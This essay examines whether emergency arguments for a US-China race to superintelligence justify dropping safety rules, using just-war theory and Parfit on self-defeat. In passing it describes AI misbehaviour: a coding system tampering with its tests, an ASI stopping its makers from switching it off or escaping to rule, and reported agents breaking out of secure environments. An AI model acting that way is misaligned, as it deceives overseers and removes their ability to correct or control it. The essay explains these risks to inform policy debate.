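# Does racing defeat its own purpose? Emergency arguments for an AI race and the risk of losing control

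## What is the emergency argument for an AI race, and what is the objection to it?

In an AI race, states or companies develop artificial intelligence as fast as they can to beat a rival, and accept lower safety to do so. The phrase now usually refers to the United States and China, whose laboratories build the most capable systems. Many people want their country to lead for ordinary reasons of trade and defence. The emergency argument is the stronger claim that a rival's possible lead in AI is so dangerous that it justifies setting aside normal constraints, including safety rules. Critics reply that racing makes a catastrophe more likely, and that an emergency cannot justify a measure that adds to the danger.

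The idea that extreme danger can suspend ordinary rules predates AI. The political philosopher Michael Walzer used the term "supreme emergency" for an imminent threat to a community's survival and freedom that is grave enough to override the ordinary rules of war. Even then, an emergency measure must meet certain conditions, including necessity and a reasonable prospect of success.

### Four terms

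Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most such tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that ASI might be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice. They add that the step from AGI to ASI could be short, because AI systems that help with AI research speed up the making of their successors, which then help more. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion.

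An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train modern systems on data and feedback rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and the training may reward something slightly different from what they wanted. For example, a coding system rewarded whenever its tests pass may learn to tamper with the tests.

Loss of control means that people can no longer constrain or correct an advanced AI system. A misaligned system is not necessarily out of control, because developers can retrain it or switch it off if they notice the fault and the system cannot stop them. An ASI might be able to stop them. Rendall and colleagues add that a state with ASI might come to rule all other states, but that an ASI that escaped its makers might take that position itself.

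A decisive military advantage is a lead large enough to overcome all rivals and their nuclear deterrents. It must overcome the deterrents because a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons can deter others from trying to conquer it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for ASI to confer such an advantage. It must bring a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement, and it must undermine rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

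### The emergency argument

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows:

1. The first state to build ASI gains a decisive military advantage.
2. A hostile rival may be first.
3. The rival's rule would be catastrophic and permanent.
4. So constraints that slow our own side down must go.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and detailed case for the three premises in June 2024, in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He based the military premise on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner reasoned that vast numbers of automated scientists could compress a century of military invention into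 less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in ASI might give as great a military advantage as the coalition had. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors to stop the remaining missiles.

The analogy supports only part of the premise. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war shows what a technological lead can do to a conventional army. The claim about nuclear deterrents relies on speculation about sensors and drones that nobody has built. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if an ASI devised them.

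Aschenbrenner argued that China could win the race, though he conceded that Chinese models in 2024 were at best level with those of second-tier American laboratories. He expected the Chinese government to mobilise once it grasped the stakes. China could then outbuild the United States, having added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the whole American grid has, and it could steal algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded laboratories. The American lead is small enough that China could still be first. When President Trump said in January 2026 that the United States led China "by a lot", Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, rated the statement half true, because experts put the lead at a few months. However, Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

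The claim of permanence assumes that AI would remove the threats that have ended dictatorships before. A ruler needs soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or join a coup. Perfectly obedient machines would remove that check, and near-perfect lie detection would expose dissenters before they could organise. Aschenbrenner did not claim to know what the Chinese Communist Party would do with such power, and said it might behave responsibly abroad. His premise is that no free country should take that risk, given the record of such regimes.

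Besides the three premises, the conclusion requires that a threat of this size overrides rules that would bind a government in normal times, and that lifting the constraints would speed the country up enough to matter. Advocates of racing seldom defend either assumption at length. Aschenbrenner did not conclude that safety rules should be dropped. He complained about the environmental reviews and permits that can delay American power projects for a decade, but he feared a tight race because it would make both sides abandon caution. He wanted a lead large enough to use part of it for safety work.

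### Who makes the argument

Public talk of an AI race mixes the emergency argument with a more familiar kind of competition. Beall (2025) told a US House committee that the United States was in two races with China. One is for commercial dominance and the economic, military and geopolitical advantage that comes with it, which is great-power competition with a new technology. The other is toward superintelligence and has no precedent. Someone can want to win the commercial race without believing that losing it would permanently end their country's freedom, or that ordinary rules must be set aside.

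Aschenbrenner uses emergency reasoning when he writes that the free world's survival is at stake. So does an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, but unlike Aschenbrenner, its author applies that reasoning to limits on AI. The author mentions what a country does in normal times to limit a technology that can easily get out of control, then writes, "Those normal times are gone." The author argues that Xi Jinping is building a superweapon, that every American delay helps him, and that lost sovereignty would not return within a lifetime, but still accepts that policymakers have some duty to mitigate the harms.

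Silicon Valley supplied much of this language. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global domination the single greatest risk of AI. This is the emergency argument, that rules at home should be loosened because the greatest danger lies abroad. Transformer observes that the story benefits the people who tell it, which is a reason to check their premises but doesn't refute them.

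In the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, unanimously made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI their top recommendation. They defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which brings it close to ASI. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" priority rating, so that the project would receive national priority. These measures come from wartime, but the commissioners justified them on competitive grounds. They argued that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power and gain economic benefits far into the century. They did not predict permanent foreign rule, and they asked for money and contracting powers but did not call for dropping safety rules.

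The Trump administration has also mostly spoken of competition. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* collects examples from 2025: an executive order on sustaining America's "global AI dominance", Vice President Vance's promise in Paris that American AI would remain the "gold standard", and the argument by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that exporting advanced chips to the Gulf states would help win the race. The administration's AI Action Plan, as quoted by the advisory firm American Global Strategies (2026), says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain "broad economic and military benefits". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to the language of emergency in June 2026, when he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to an article on Senator Jim Banks's website, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American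 officials warn* (2026). Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

But the administration does conclude that constraints must go. It has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning, and IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* reports Trump's argument that separate state rules on AI would let China, with its faster moves and lighter barriers, gain ground. Aschenbrenner, who describes the emergency at greatest length, does not ask for weaker safety, while the officials who want fewer rules usually cite growth and leadership. Those may be good reasons to cut a particular rule, but they are too weak to justify accepting a risk of catastrophe. Anyone who wants to justify that risk has to argue that there is an emergency.

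Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is seriously concerned about China but doesn't make the emergency argument. Its *2028* (2026) calls a Chinese lead one of the greatest threats to a good outcome and urges tighter export controls on chips. But it describes an ongoing contest for advantage, rather than a race with a finish line after which one side has won. It also warns that a neck-and-neck race would pressure companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate.

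### The objection

A critic can grant that the emergency is real and still resist the conclusion:

1. An emergency licenses only measures that reduce the threat.
2. Dropping safety constraints raises the odds of loss of control.
3. So the emergency does not license dropping them.

A ship's captain in a storm may throw cargo overboard, because a lighter ship is more likely to stay afloat. The storm doesn't justify throwing out the pumps, which are also heavy but help keep the ship afloat. According to the objection, safety constraints on AI are like the pumps.

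Katzke and Futerman argue from assumptions that advocates of racing already hold, which gives the objection much of its force. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that if ASI could defeat a superpower's armed forces, an ASI out of control would threaten the survival of the state that built it. A decisive military advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, which is also when control is, in theory, hardest to keep, and competition adds pressure to build the system before adequate controls exist. They believe that a race would also raise the risk of war between great powers and of tyranny at home, but loss of control alone can support the objection.

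The same thought has entered public debate. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant. Shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi, Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, pointed to recent reports of AI agents that broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, sits on the board of a political committee that campaigns for AI guardrails.

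The objection has a gap, because "the threat" in its opening premise could mean only the rival's victory, which a reckless race might well make less likely. To close the gap, the critic has to count loss of control as part of the threat and show that racing adds more danger than it removes. If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, and racing cuts the chance of the rival's victory by ten percentage points, the objection succeeds only if racing raises the chance of loss of control by more than ten points.

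### What each reply denies

Some defenders of racing dispute this comparison. They hold that rule by a rival is worse or more likely than losing control, so some added risk of losing control is worth accepting. Andreessen's ranking of the dangers commits him to a similar view. These defenders can accept both stated premises of the objection, but they deny its unstated premise that racing adds more danger than it removes.

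A different reply is based on what the rival would do. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that China would benefit from American restraint, and even Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. If a Chinese laboratory would build an uncontrollable system anyway, American caution might not lower the overall odds of loss of control. The reply is therefore that premise 2 is false if the rival would keep racing without the United States. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) offers a middle position, provided that the United States seriously pursues reciprocal Chinese restraint.

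Aschenbrenner and Anthropic accept that a close race erodes safety, but they deny that trying to stay ahead requires a country to drop its safety constraints, because a comfortable lead would leave time for precautions. Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He argues that safety rules would not make America lose the race. If he is right, the emergency argument gives no reason to remove them, however grave the emergency.

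Officials who speak of unnecessary barriers deny premise 2 for particular rules. Dropping a permit requirement that delays a power line, for example, may have no effect on whether people can control an AI system. The dispute is over which rules do affect that control.

Some sceptics reject the opening premise of the emergency argument without relying on the objection, and their view gives no support to racing either. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that the first country to reach superintelligence would keep it to itself for long, given that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

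None of these replies undermines the principle that an emergency justifies only measures that reduce the threat. To reject it, a defender of racing would have to take the slogan that America must win "at all costs" literally, and accept even measures that leave the country in greater danger than before.

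## What must an emergency measure achieve to be justified?

The objection to racing rests on the principle that an emergency justifies only measures that reduce the threat. The principle comes from the ethics of self-defence and war, where philosophers have long asked when danger permits harm that would otherwise be wrong. Three conditions from that debate matter here. The necessity condition requires that no less harmful measure would avert the threat about as well. The success condition requires that a harmful measure have a reasonable prospect of averting the threat. Proportionality requires that a measure not cause excessive harm compared with the harm it prevents.

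### One attack, three conditions

According to *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012), philosophers generally agree on four conditions for justified self-defence. The defender must face an unjustified threat and have some ground for putting his own interests before the attacker's, and his response must be proportionate and necessary. If Attacker is trying to murder Defender, the first two conditions are met, because murder is an unjustified threat and Attacker's responsibility for it gives Defender a reason to favour himself. Only proportionality and necessity remain in question.

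If Defender can save his life only by killing Attacker, the killing is proportionate. Killing her would be disproportionate if she meant only to break his wrist, even if nothing milder would stop her. If she means to kill him but he could stop her just as surely by breaking her leg, killing her is proportionate but unnecessary. In a case adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), Attacker has already given Defender a lethal poison that has no antidote. Shooting her cannot save him, so it fails the success condition.

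Lazar's list leaves out the success condition. Necessity already rules out defensive harm that achieves nothing, but the success condition is not redundant, because effectiveness comes in degrees. As McMahan explains in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, effectiveness covers both the probability that a measure averts the threatened harm and how much of that harm it averts. Defender's only available measure might have almost no chance of success. Whether he may use it then depends on how high a chance is morally required.

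Proportionality also depends on who suffers the harm. McMahan calls it "narrow" when the harm falls on people who have made themselves liable to it, as Attacker has by attempting murder, and "wide" when the harm falls on people who have done nothing to lose their rights. A measure that harms such people must be the lesser evil, meaning that it must do substantially less harm than it prevents. Most emergency measures fall under this stricter test because they put bystanders at risk.

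### Necessity as a trade-off

On the everyday view, a harm is necessary if the defender could not have averted the threat by doing less harm. Lazar first revises this view in two ways. He weights harms morally, so that a bystander's broken arm counts for more than the attacker's, and he judges necessity by what a reasonable person could have known at the time. If a hidden button under the defender's desk would have raised a barrier between him and the attacker, but he had no way of knowing about it, he did not act wrongly by shooting.

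Choosing between options is harder when they differ in their chances of working. Suppose Defender can disarm Attacker, which would break one of her ribs and has a 50 per cent chance of saving him, or shoot her dead, which has a 90 per cent chance. A rule that he must do the least harm that might work would require him to disarm her, even if that had only a 10 per cent chance of saving him. This gives his life almost no weight. A rule that he may choose whichever proportionate option is most likely to work gives her life too little weight, because it would let him kill her rather than break her rib even if disarming her had an 85 per cent chance of success. Lazar considers setting a threshold for an acceptable chance of success, but finds that similar counterexamples arise around any threshold.

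Lazar concludes that necessity is a trade-off between harm inflicted and risk averted. Defender should compare his options in pairs and ask whether the extra harm of one is worth the extra risk it removes. In the example, he must ask whether raising his chance of living by 40 percentage points justifies killing Attacker instead of breaking her rib. Lazar gives no formula for answering this, but he illustrates the comparison with numbers, all weighted for probability and moral importance. One option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second inflicts five more units to avert four more, so one unit is superfluous and the option is unnecessary. It would pass this comparison if it averted 16.

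We judge whether a measure is proportionate by comparing it with doing no harm, and whether it is necessary by comparing it with every available alternative. Doing no harm is usually one of those alternatives, so a measure that passes the necessity test normally passes the proportionality test too.

McMahan reached a similar view independently. In one of his cases, ten murderers are about to kill 100 people. A rescuer can kill all ten, which has a 99 per cent chance of saving all 100, or kill one murderer in a way that is certain to save them but also kills two bystanders. McMahan thinks that both options are proportionate but that the rescuer must choose the first. If he is right, people facing even a very grave threat must sometimes accept slightly more danger to spare the innocent.

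Uncertainty about the threat makes necessity harder to satisfy, because if Defender may have misread the situation, the harm he inflicts weighs more and the danger he averts weighs less. A person under attack can usually see who is attacking and what would stop it, but soldiers often cannot tell whether the larger threat to their country is real or unjustified, or whether killing a particular enemy will help avert it. Lazar infers that the standard for war must be looser than the one for individuals, since otherwise hardly any killing in war would meet it. The same facts could also be a reason to doubt that as many wars are justified.

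### How good must the chances be?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a case from the philosopher Daniel Statman that challenges any requirement that defensive harm be effective. A gang has surrounded Wayne's shelter and means to kill him. He has a few bullets left and could shoot one or two of them, but the gang would almost certainly still kill him. If he may harm them only when it would protect him, he must apparently put down his gun and wait, a conclusion few people accept.

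One reply is that Wayne's resistance instead defends his honour or dignity. McMahan accepts that a harm that affirmed the victim's moral status would not be ineffective, even though it would not reduce the physical threat. This may be enough to justify Wayne's resistance, since his targets are would-be murderers, but it would be a poor reason for harming bystanders.

The standard is traditionally higher for war. In *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* (2014), Suzanne Uniacke defends the common view that a state needs a reasonable prospect of success before it goes to war, while an individual may fight back against long odds. She traces the difference to the nature of political authority. In *Against the Odds* (Blog of the APA, 2024), Gerald Lang makes the related point that soldiers fight because someone has commanded them to. Unlike Wayne, who gambles with what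 remains of his own life, a government gambles with the lives of people who may have had no say.

Critics answer that such a condition favours bullies, because the stronger an aggressor becomes, the less right its victims have to resist. Lawfare's *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars* uses Ukraine as a test case. In February 2022 experts expected Kyiv to fall within a week, so by their forecasts Ukraine would have failed the condition when Russia invaded. The forecasts were wrong, which is a reason not to require a high chance of success or put much trust in early estimates.

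Even the lenient standard for individuals has a minimum requirement. *The Vindication of Good Over Evil* (Husak, 2018) quotes Uniacke's view that a person cannot justify force as self-defence, or even as attempted self-defence, unless he believes it can fend off the threat "to some extent".

### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) argues that a supreme emergency requires a danger that is both imminent and exceptionally grave. A distant horror does not qualify, and neither does an imminent but ordinary defeat. Walzer thinks politicians tend to rely on imminence alone. He quotes the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who argued in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that the consequences of defeat are what matter, and that losing a province or paying an indemnity is different from the enslavement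 or murder of a people.

Nazism is his clearest example of a grave enough danger. He extends the permission, "not without hesitation and worry", to a single nation threatened with enslavement or extermination. Even then, leaders may attack the innocent only if they have no other way to fight and win. The victims keep their rights, so a leader who overrides those rights commits a crime, though one he may have to commit.

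Many critics think the supreme emergency doctrine is incoherent. Colaner describes the paradox that just war theory seems to say both that armies may never target civilians and that they sometimes may. In *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, Lund (2011) reports the charge that the exemption contradicts Walzer's own attacks on utilitarianism, realism and terrorism, and answers that it is narrow and fits Walzer's belief in the value of political communities. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether the exemption is neutral, meaning that an enemy could invoke it too. If it is, each side can claim it whenever it fears destruction, and civilians on both sides lose protection.

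Walzer does not think that an individual may kill bystanders to save his own life, and he admits that he cannot fully explain why a nation should be allowed to do more. He suggests that people can live in a world where murder sometimes happens, but that a world in which whole peoples are massacred or enslaved is unbearable. Even someone who doubts this can ask what the doctrine would require of an emergency measure if it were sound.

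### The bombing of German cities

Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing campaign. In June 1940 the Royal Air Force still had orders to identify its targets and not to bomb indiscriminately. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command was told simply to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 its orders were to aim at residential areas, not dockyards or factories. By Walzer's figures, the campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured 780,000.

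Walzer argues that Britain's decision to bomb German cities was defensible when it was made. France had fallen, Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and Britain had no other offensive weapon. Navigation at night was so poor that the bombers could not reasonably aim at anything smaller than a fairly large city. But he dates the end of the emergency to the summer of 1942. By then the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, and Churchill wrote that other ways of winning had opened up. Most of the Germans killed in the raids died after that, and Walzer finds no moral justification for their deaths.

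He sees a similar lapse in the American atomic bomb project. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build the weapon first. In November 1944 they learned that the Germans had made little progress. That ended the emergency, but the project continued, and the United States used the bomb against Japan.

The Butt Report of August 1941 is the best contemporary evidence on the separate question of whether the bombing met the success condition. According to the British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted the bombers' accuracy and had a member of the War Cabinet secretariat named Butt investigate it. Butt examined more than 600 photographs that crews had taken on night raids in June and July, together with records of the operations.

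He concluded that of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three for targets in the French ports, but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen without a moon. A third of the aircraft that set out did not claim to have attacked, so only between a fifth and a quarter of all those sent got within five miles. A circle of that radius covers more than 75 square miles, much of it open country.

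Air force commanders disputed the figures. Sir Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, thought that such poor bombing could not have caused the damage Germany was known to have suffered. His senior staff officer objected that the weather had been unusually bad and that the photographs covered only a tenth of the sorties. Butt himself pointed out that crews had not taken nearly half the photographs at the moment of bombing. These are fair reasons to doubt the exact proportions, but Peirse's own estimates had been little better. In October 1940 he had estimated that one aircraft in three found its primary target on shorter flights and one in five on longer ones.

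The report ended any serious hope of hitting factories and railway yards at night, and the Air Staff turned to a plan for destroying whole towns. They found that the Coventry raid had cut the city's economic activity by 63 per cent and that recovery took 35 days. They calculated that doing this repeatedly to 43 German towns with 15 million inhabitants would take 4,000 heavy bombers. Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, told Churchill that with that force Bomber Command could break Germany in six months.

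Churchill thought it "very disputable" that bombing alone could decide the war, and said that the most one could expect was a heavy and growing annoyance to the enemy. He had reason to distrust forecasts about air power. Before the war, he recalled, the authorities had provided 750,000 hospital beds for air-raid casualties and never needed more than 6,000. Portal replied that Britain's whole strategy and war production already depended on the bomber, and that if Churchill no longer believed in it, the country would need a new plan at once. Churchill reassured him that the policy stood, but added that nobody could be certain of any method of winning and that the only plan was to persevere.

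On this evidence, the bombing did not meet the success condition in 1941 if success meant crippling Germany in time to avert a British defeat. On the night of 7 November, Bomber Command sent out 400 aircraft, a tenth of the number Portal wanted, and lost 37 of them. Within a week it had orders to conserve its strength for the following spring. New navigation aids and larger bombers were on the way, but the hope of a decisive offensive had moved to 1943. By Walzer's dating, the emergency would be over before the bombers could do much more, so it could not justify those later raids.

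Defenders of the campaign could answer that Britain had no other way to strike Germany directly. Webster and Frankland count this among the most convincing arguments for the Air Staff's plan, and add that the raids reminded the Soviet Union that it had an ally in the west. But a lack of alternatives would help show that the bombing was necessary, and would be little evidence that it would work. Britain also had some alternatives. As Walzer notes, it could have postponed its offensive or used the bombers to support its armies.

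Portal's reply raises a further difficulty, because Britain's own choices had helped to narrow its options. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a victim who destroys his stun gun and can then stop his attacker only by shooting him dead. Many would say he cannot plead necessity. The philosopher Jonas Haeg thinks a defender's earlier choices do not count against him if the attacker is culpable, but do make it harder to justify harming someone who is not to blame. Most people in the bombed districts had attacked nobody, so even on Haeg's view Britain could not justify bombing them simply by citing the weapons it had.

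### The wager

The strongest objection to the success condition is that it asks too much of people who stand to lose everything. If the alternative is a Nazi victory, even a small chance of preventing it seems worth taking. Walzer describes Britain's choice this way, as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". The person making the wager cannot know that the crime will help. He can only study the case closely, take the best advice, look for alternatives and make sure that his fear is neither hysterical nor self-serving. Walzer thinks that someone who has done this must wager, because the risk of doing nothing is too great.

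The reply is powerful because the reduction in risk needed to justify a given measure shrinks towards zero as the disaster gets worse. Suppose a measure does harm *C* and lowers the probability of a disaster of harm *S* by *p*. Counting only expected harm, the measure is worth taking when *p* × *S* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*S*. If the disaster is a thousand times worse than the measure, lowering its probability by just more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

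Walzer would not put it like this, because he declines to assign figures to Britain's chances and thinks that respect for rights should normally stop people from calculating with innocent lives at all. He also imagines that the probability of Germany's eventual defeat would be "radically reduced" without the bombing, so the bombing would have to make a large difference, not just offer some chance of helping. That is a much stronger claim than the bare reply needs, and the Butt Report makes it hard to believe that the bombing made such a difference in 1941.

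The bare reply would also justify almost anything when the stakes are high enough, because almost any proposal has some slight chance of averting a disaster. And when the supposed benefit is tiny, it is hard to tell whether the measure helps at all. Churchill observed in September 1941 that German raids had "stimulated and strengthened" the British people. If British raids had the same effect on the Germans, they were helping to keep Germany in the war. Portal thought that only light raids had this effect and that heavier ones would break morale, but in 1941 neither man could prove his case.

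### Measures that add to the threat

An emergency measure's chance of success must be compared with the chance of survival without it. Suppose that Defender is now hiding from Attacker in the dark. If he stays still, he has a 30 per cent chance of surviving. If he shoots, he may hit her, but the flash will show her where he is, and his chance of surviving falls to 20 per cent. Shooting would be worth the risk if he were otherwise certain to die, but here it makes his death more likely, so he would do better to keep still.

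High stakes can excuse a measure that may well fail, but not one that adds to the threat. In the arithmetic above, such a measure makes *p* negative, so *p* × *S* becomes a further harm on top of *C*, and that harm grows with the stakes. Someone who believes that defeat would be immeasurably awful therefore has especially strong reason to reject a measure that makes defeat more likely. Uniacke's minimum condition for self-defence supports the same conclusion, since a defender who expects his act to increase the danger cannot believe that it will fend the danger off.

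Walzer's book gives an example from the months before the bombing. In the winter of 1939–40 Churchill, then navy minister, wanted to mine Norwegian waters to cut off the Swedish ore that German ships carried along the coast. Norway was neutral, and he appealed to a "supreme emergency" to override its rights. The British laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany invaded Norway the next day. Walzer regards the invasion as a response to months of British planning, which German agents knew about in some detail. Churchill had expected and even hoped for a German response, but his forces were unready for it and had to evacuate. Germany kept its ore, as it would have if Britain had respected Norway's neutrality, and now occupied Norway as well. Hitler might have invaded anyway. But if British plans helped bring on the invasion, they not only failed to cut off the ore but also left Britain facing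 a stronger enemy.

A measure can create a new danger without increasing the overall danger. Surgery sometimes kills, but patients are right to choose it when it lowers their total risk of dying.

A measure can also do damage by using up the means of defence. Britain devoted 40 to 50 per cent of its war production to its air forces, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report*. That figure includes the fighters that defended the country, but a large bomber force still took factories and trained men from other work. If those resources would have done more good elsewhere, the bombing could have been better than nothing and still worse for Britain than the best alternative. The losses of November 1941 were a more direct danger because they were shrinking the force that was supposed to win the war later. By ordering Bomber Command to save its strength, the government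 accepted that attacking harder in the short run could leave Britain weaker.

On Lazar's standard, whether a measure counts as adding to the threat depends on the evidence available when people decide, not on hindsight. If Defender had good reason to think that shooting would save him, he did nothing wrong even if the flash gave him away. But Walzer's wager also requires leaders to study the case as closely as they can, so they cannot plead ignorance if they ignored signs that a measure would backfire. Cherwell's decision to have the photographs examined is a model of such study.

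The same distinction applies to an AI race. For the stakes to justify a race programme, it must reduce the overall risk of catastrophe, including loss of control. If advocates are right about the stakes, they can defend a programme that does this even if it will probably fail to beat the rival.

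## In what sense would an AI race defeat its own purpose?

Critics often call an AI race self-defeating if it adds to the overall danger, and Katzke and Futerman use the word in the subtitle of their paper. The charge is attractive because it judges racing by the racers' own aim, and so seems to need no agreement about values. But the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished several ways a policy can defeat its purpose, and not all of them are reasons to give it up.

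### Parfit's distinctions

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examined theories about how people should act. Each theory gives people certain aims. The self-interest theory, for example, gives each person the aim that his own life go as well as possible. A theory is self-defeating when following it, or trying to, makes people achieve those aims less well.

Self-defeat is direct when it results from successfully following a theory, and indirect when it results from trying to follow it or from being the kind of person who always tries. It can also be individual, when one person frustrates his own aims by following the theory, or collective, when everyone follows it and this frustrates each person's aims.

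The self-interest theory is often indirectly self-defeating for an individual. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver a reward for taking him home, but he can pay only when they arrive. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise, and the other driver can tell. He spends the night in the desert because of his disposition, even though he never chooses the worse of the options open to him.

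A person can also fail through bad judgement. A thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it may often end up in prison. Parfit sets such cases aside because the thief is at fault rather than the theory.

Commuting can be directly and collectively self-defeating. Each commuter gets to work faster by driving, whatever the others do, but if all drive, each travels more slowly than if all took the bus. No one has made a mistake, since each driver chose the quicker option for himself.

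### When self-defeat refutes a theory

Parfit thinks being self-defeating doesn't necessarily refute a theory. The stranded driver's trouble comes from his disposition, and the self-interest theory gives him no reason to keep it. If becoming trustworthy would be better for him, he should do so if he can. Parfit compares this to a doctor advising a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient stays and dies, the death doesn't show that the advice was bad.

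The commuter case does not refute the self-interest theory either. The theory is about what is rational for each individual, and is not meant as a code that makes everyone better off. A commuter who drives still arrives sooner than he would if he alone took the bus, and he loses time because the others drive too.

Parfit thinks morality is different because it is about how we should all act. Ordinary morality requires parents to put their own children first. Suppose that two parents cannot communicate, and that each can save either his own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. If both follow ordinary morality and save their own child from the lesser harm, both children suffer the greater one. Parfit concludes that ordinary morality should be revised so that, in such cases, people stop favouring their own, provided that enough others do the same. He extends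 the point to governments, most of which believe they should put their own citizens first, even though this can leave the citizens of every country worse off.

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, disagreed with Parfit on both points. He thought indirect self-defeat was more damaging than Parfit allowed, because people find it hard to know what will be best for them. Following a moral code might serve their own good more reliably than following their own judgement, but they might be unable to believe this when it mattered. Adams also denied that ordinary morality fails by its own standard. He cited Arthur Kuflik's argument that ordinary morality already requires fishermen who share a declining stock to make a joint effort to limit their catch. Parfit came to accept this point.

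### One country racing, and two

An AI race is a policy that a government adopts as a means to something else, so self-defeat is a more serious problem for a race than for a theory about ultimate aims. If a government races to make its country safer and racing makes it less safe, the aim is still good, but the race is no longer justified. Parfit could ignore the thief's record because he was testing the theory that people should pursue their own good, but someone deciding whether to steal should take that record seriously.

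One country's race could be indirectly self-defeating in either of the ways Parfit describes. Like the thief, its officials might judge that each shortcut makes the country safer, and often be wrong. Or the country might be like the stranded driver. If other governments know that it will seize any military advantage it can get, they will not believe its promises of restraint, and may act against it before it gets the advantage. Adams's worry about judgement applies to governments too. If frightened officials are bad at telling what will protect the country, fixed rules may protect it better than letting them do whatever seems safest.

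Two countries can also defeat their own purposes together, even if neither makes a mistake. Parfit discusses the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side would do best if it alone secretly developed new weapons, because it might later be able to dictate to the other. It would do worst if only the other side developed them. So both develop them, at great expense, and neither gains an advantage over the other. Both are also less secure than if neither had developed them.

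But Parfit doubted that the arms race had this structure, which requires that neither side's choice affect the other's. This might be true of secret research. It is less plausible for building and deploying weapons, which each side can observe. And because both sides face the choice repeatedly, restraint by one may lead to restraint by the other. He also doubted that progress in research alone would let either side dictate to the other. Advocates of an AI race have to reject this last doubt, since they believe a laboratory breakthrough could decide the race.

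Parfit's definition of direct self-defeat requires certainty, and nobody can be certain how an AI race would end. A critic of the race therefore needs his version for risky cases, in which each party improves its own expected outcome but together they make everyone's expected outcome worse.

If the race is only collectively self-defeating, each country may still be doing the best it can for itself, given what the other is doing. That defends racing on grounds of self-interest, but the emergency argument is a moral one about what a government may do to protect its people. On Parfit's view, a moral duty to put one's own citizens first needs revising if it leaves the citizens of both countries worse off. But his revision would not require one government to hold back alone, since it applies only when enough others hold back too.

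### The internal critique

Katzke and Futerman call their argument an internal critique because it starts from two assumptions that advocates of racing need. The first is that ASI gives a decisive military advantage to the state that builds it first. The second is that states understand this and act mainly to secure their own survival. Katzke and Futerman then describe three barriers a country would have to get past to win: war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home.

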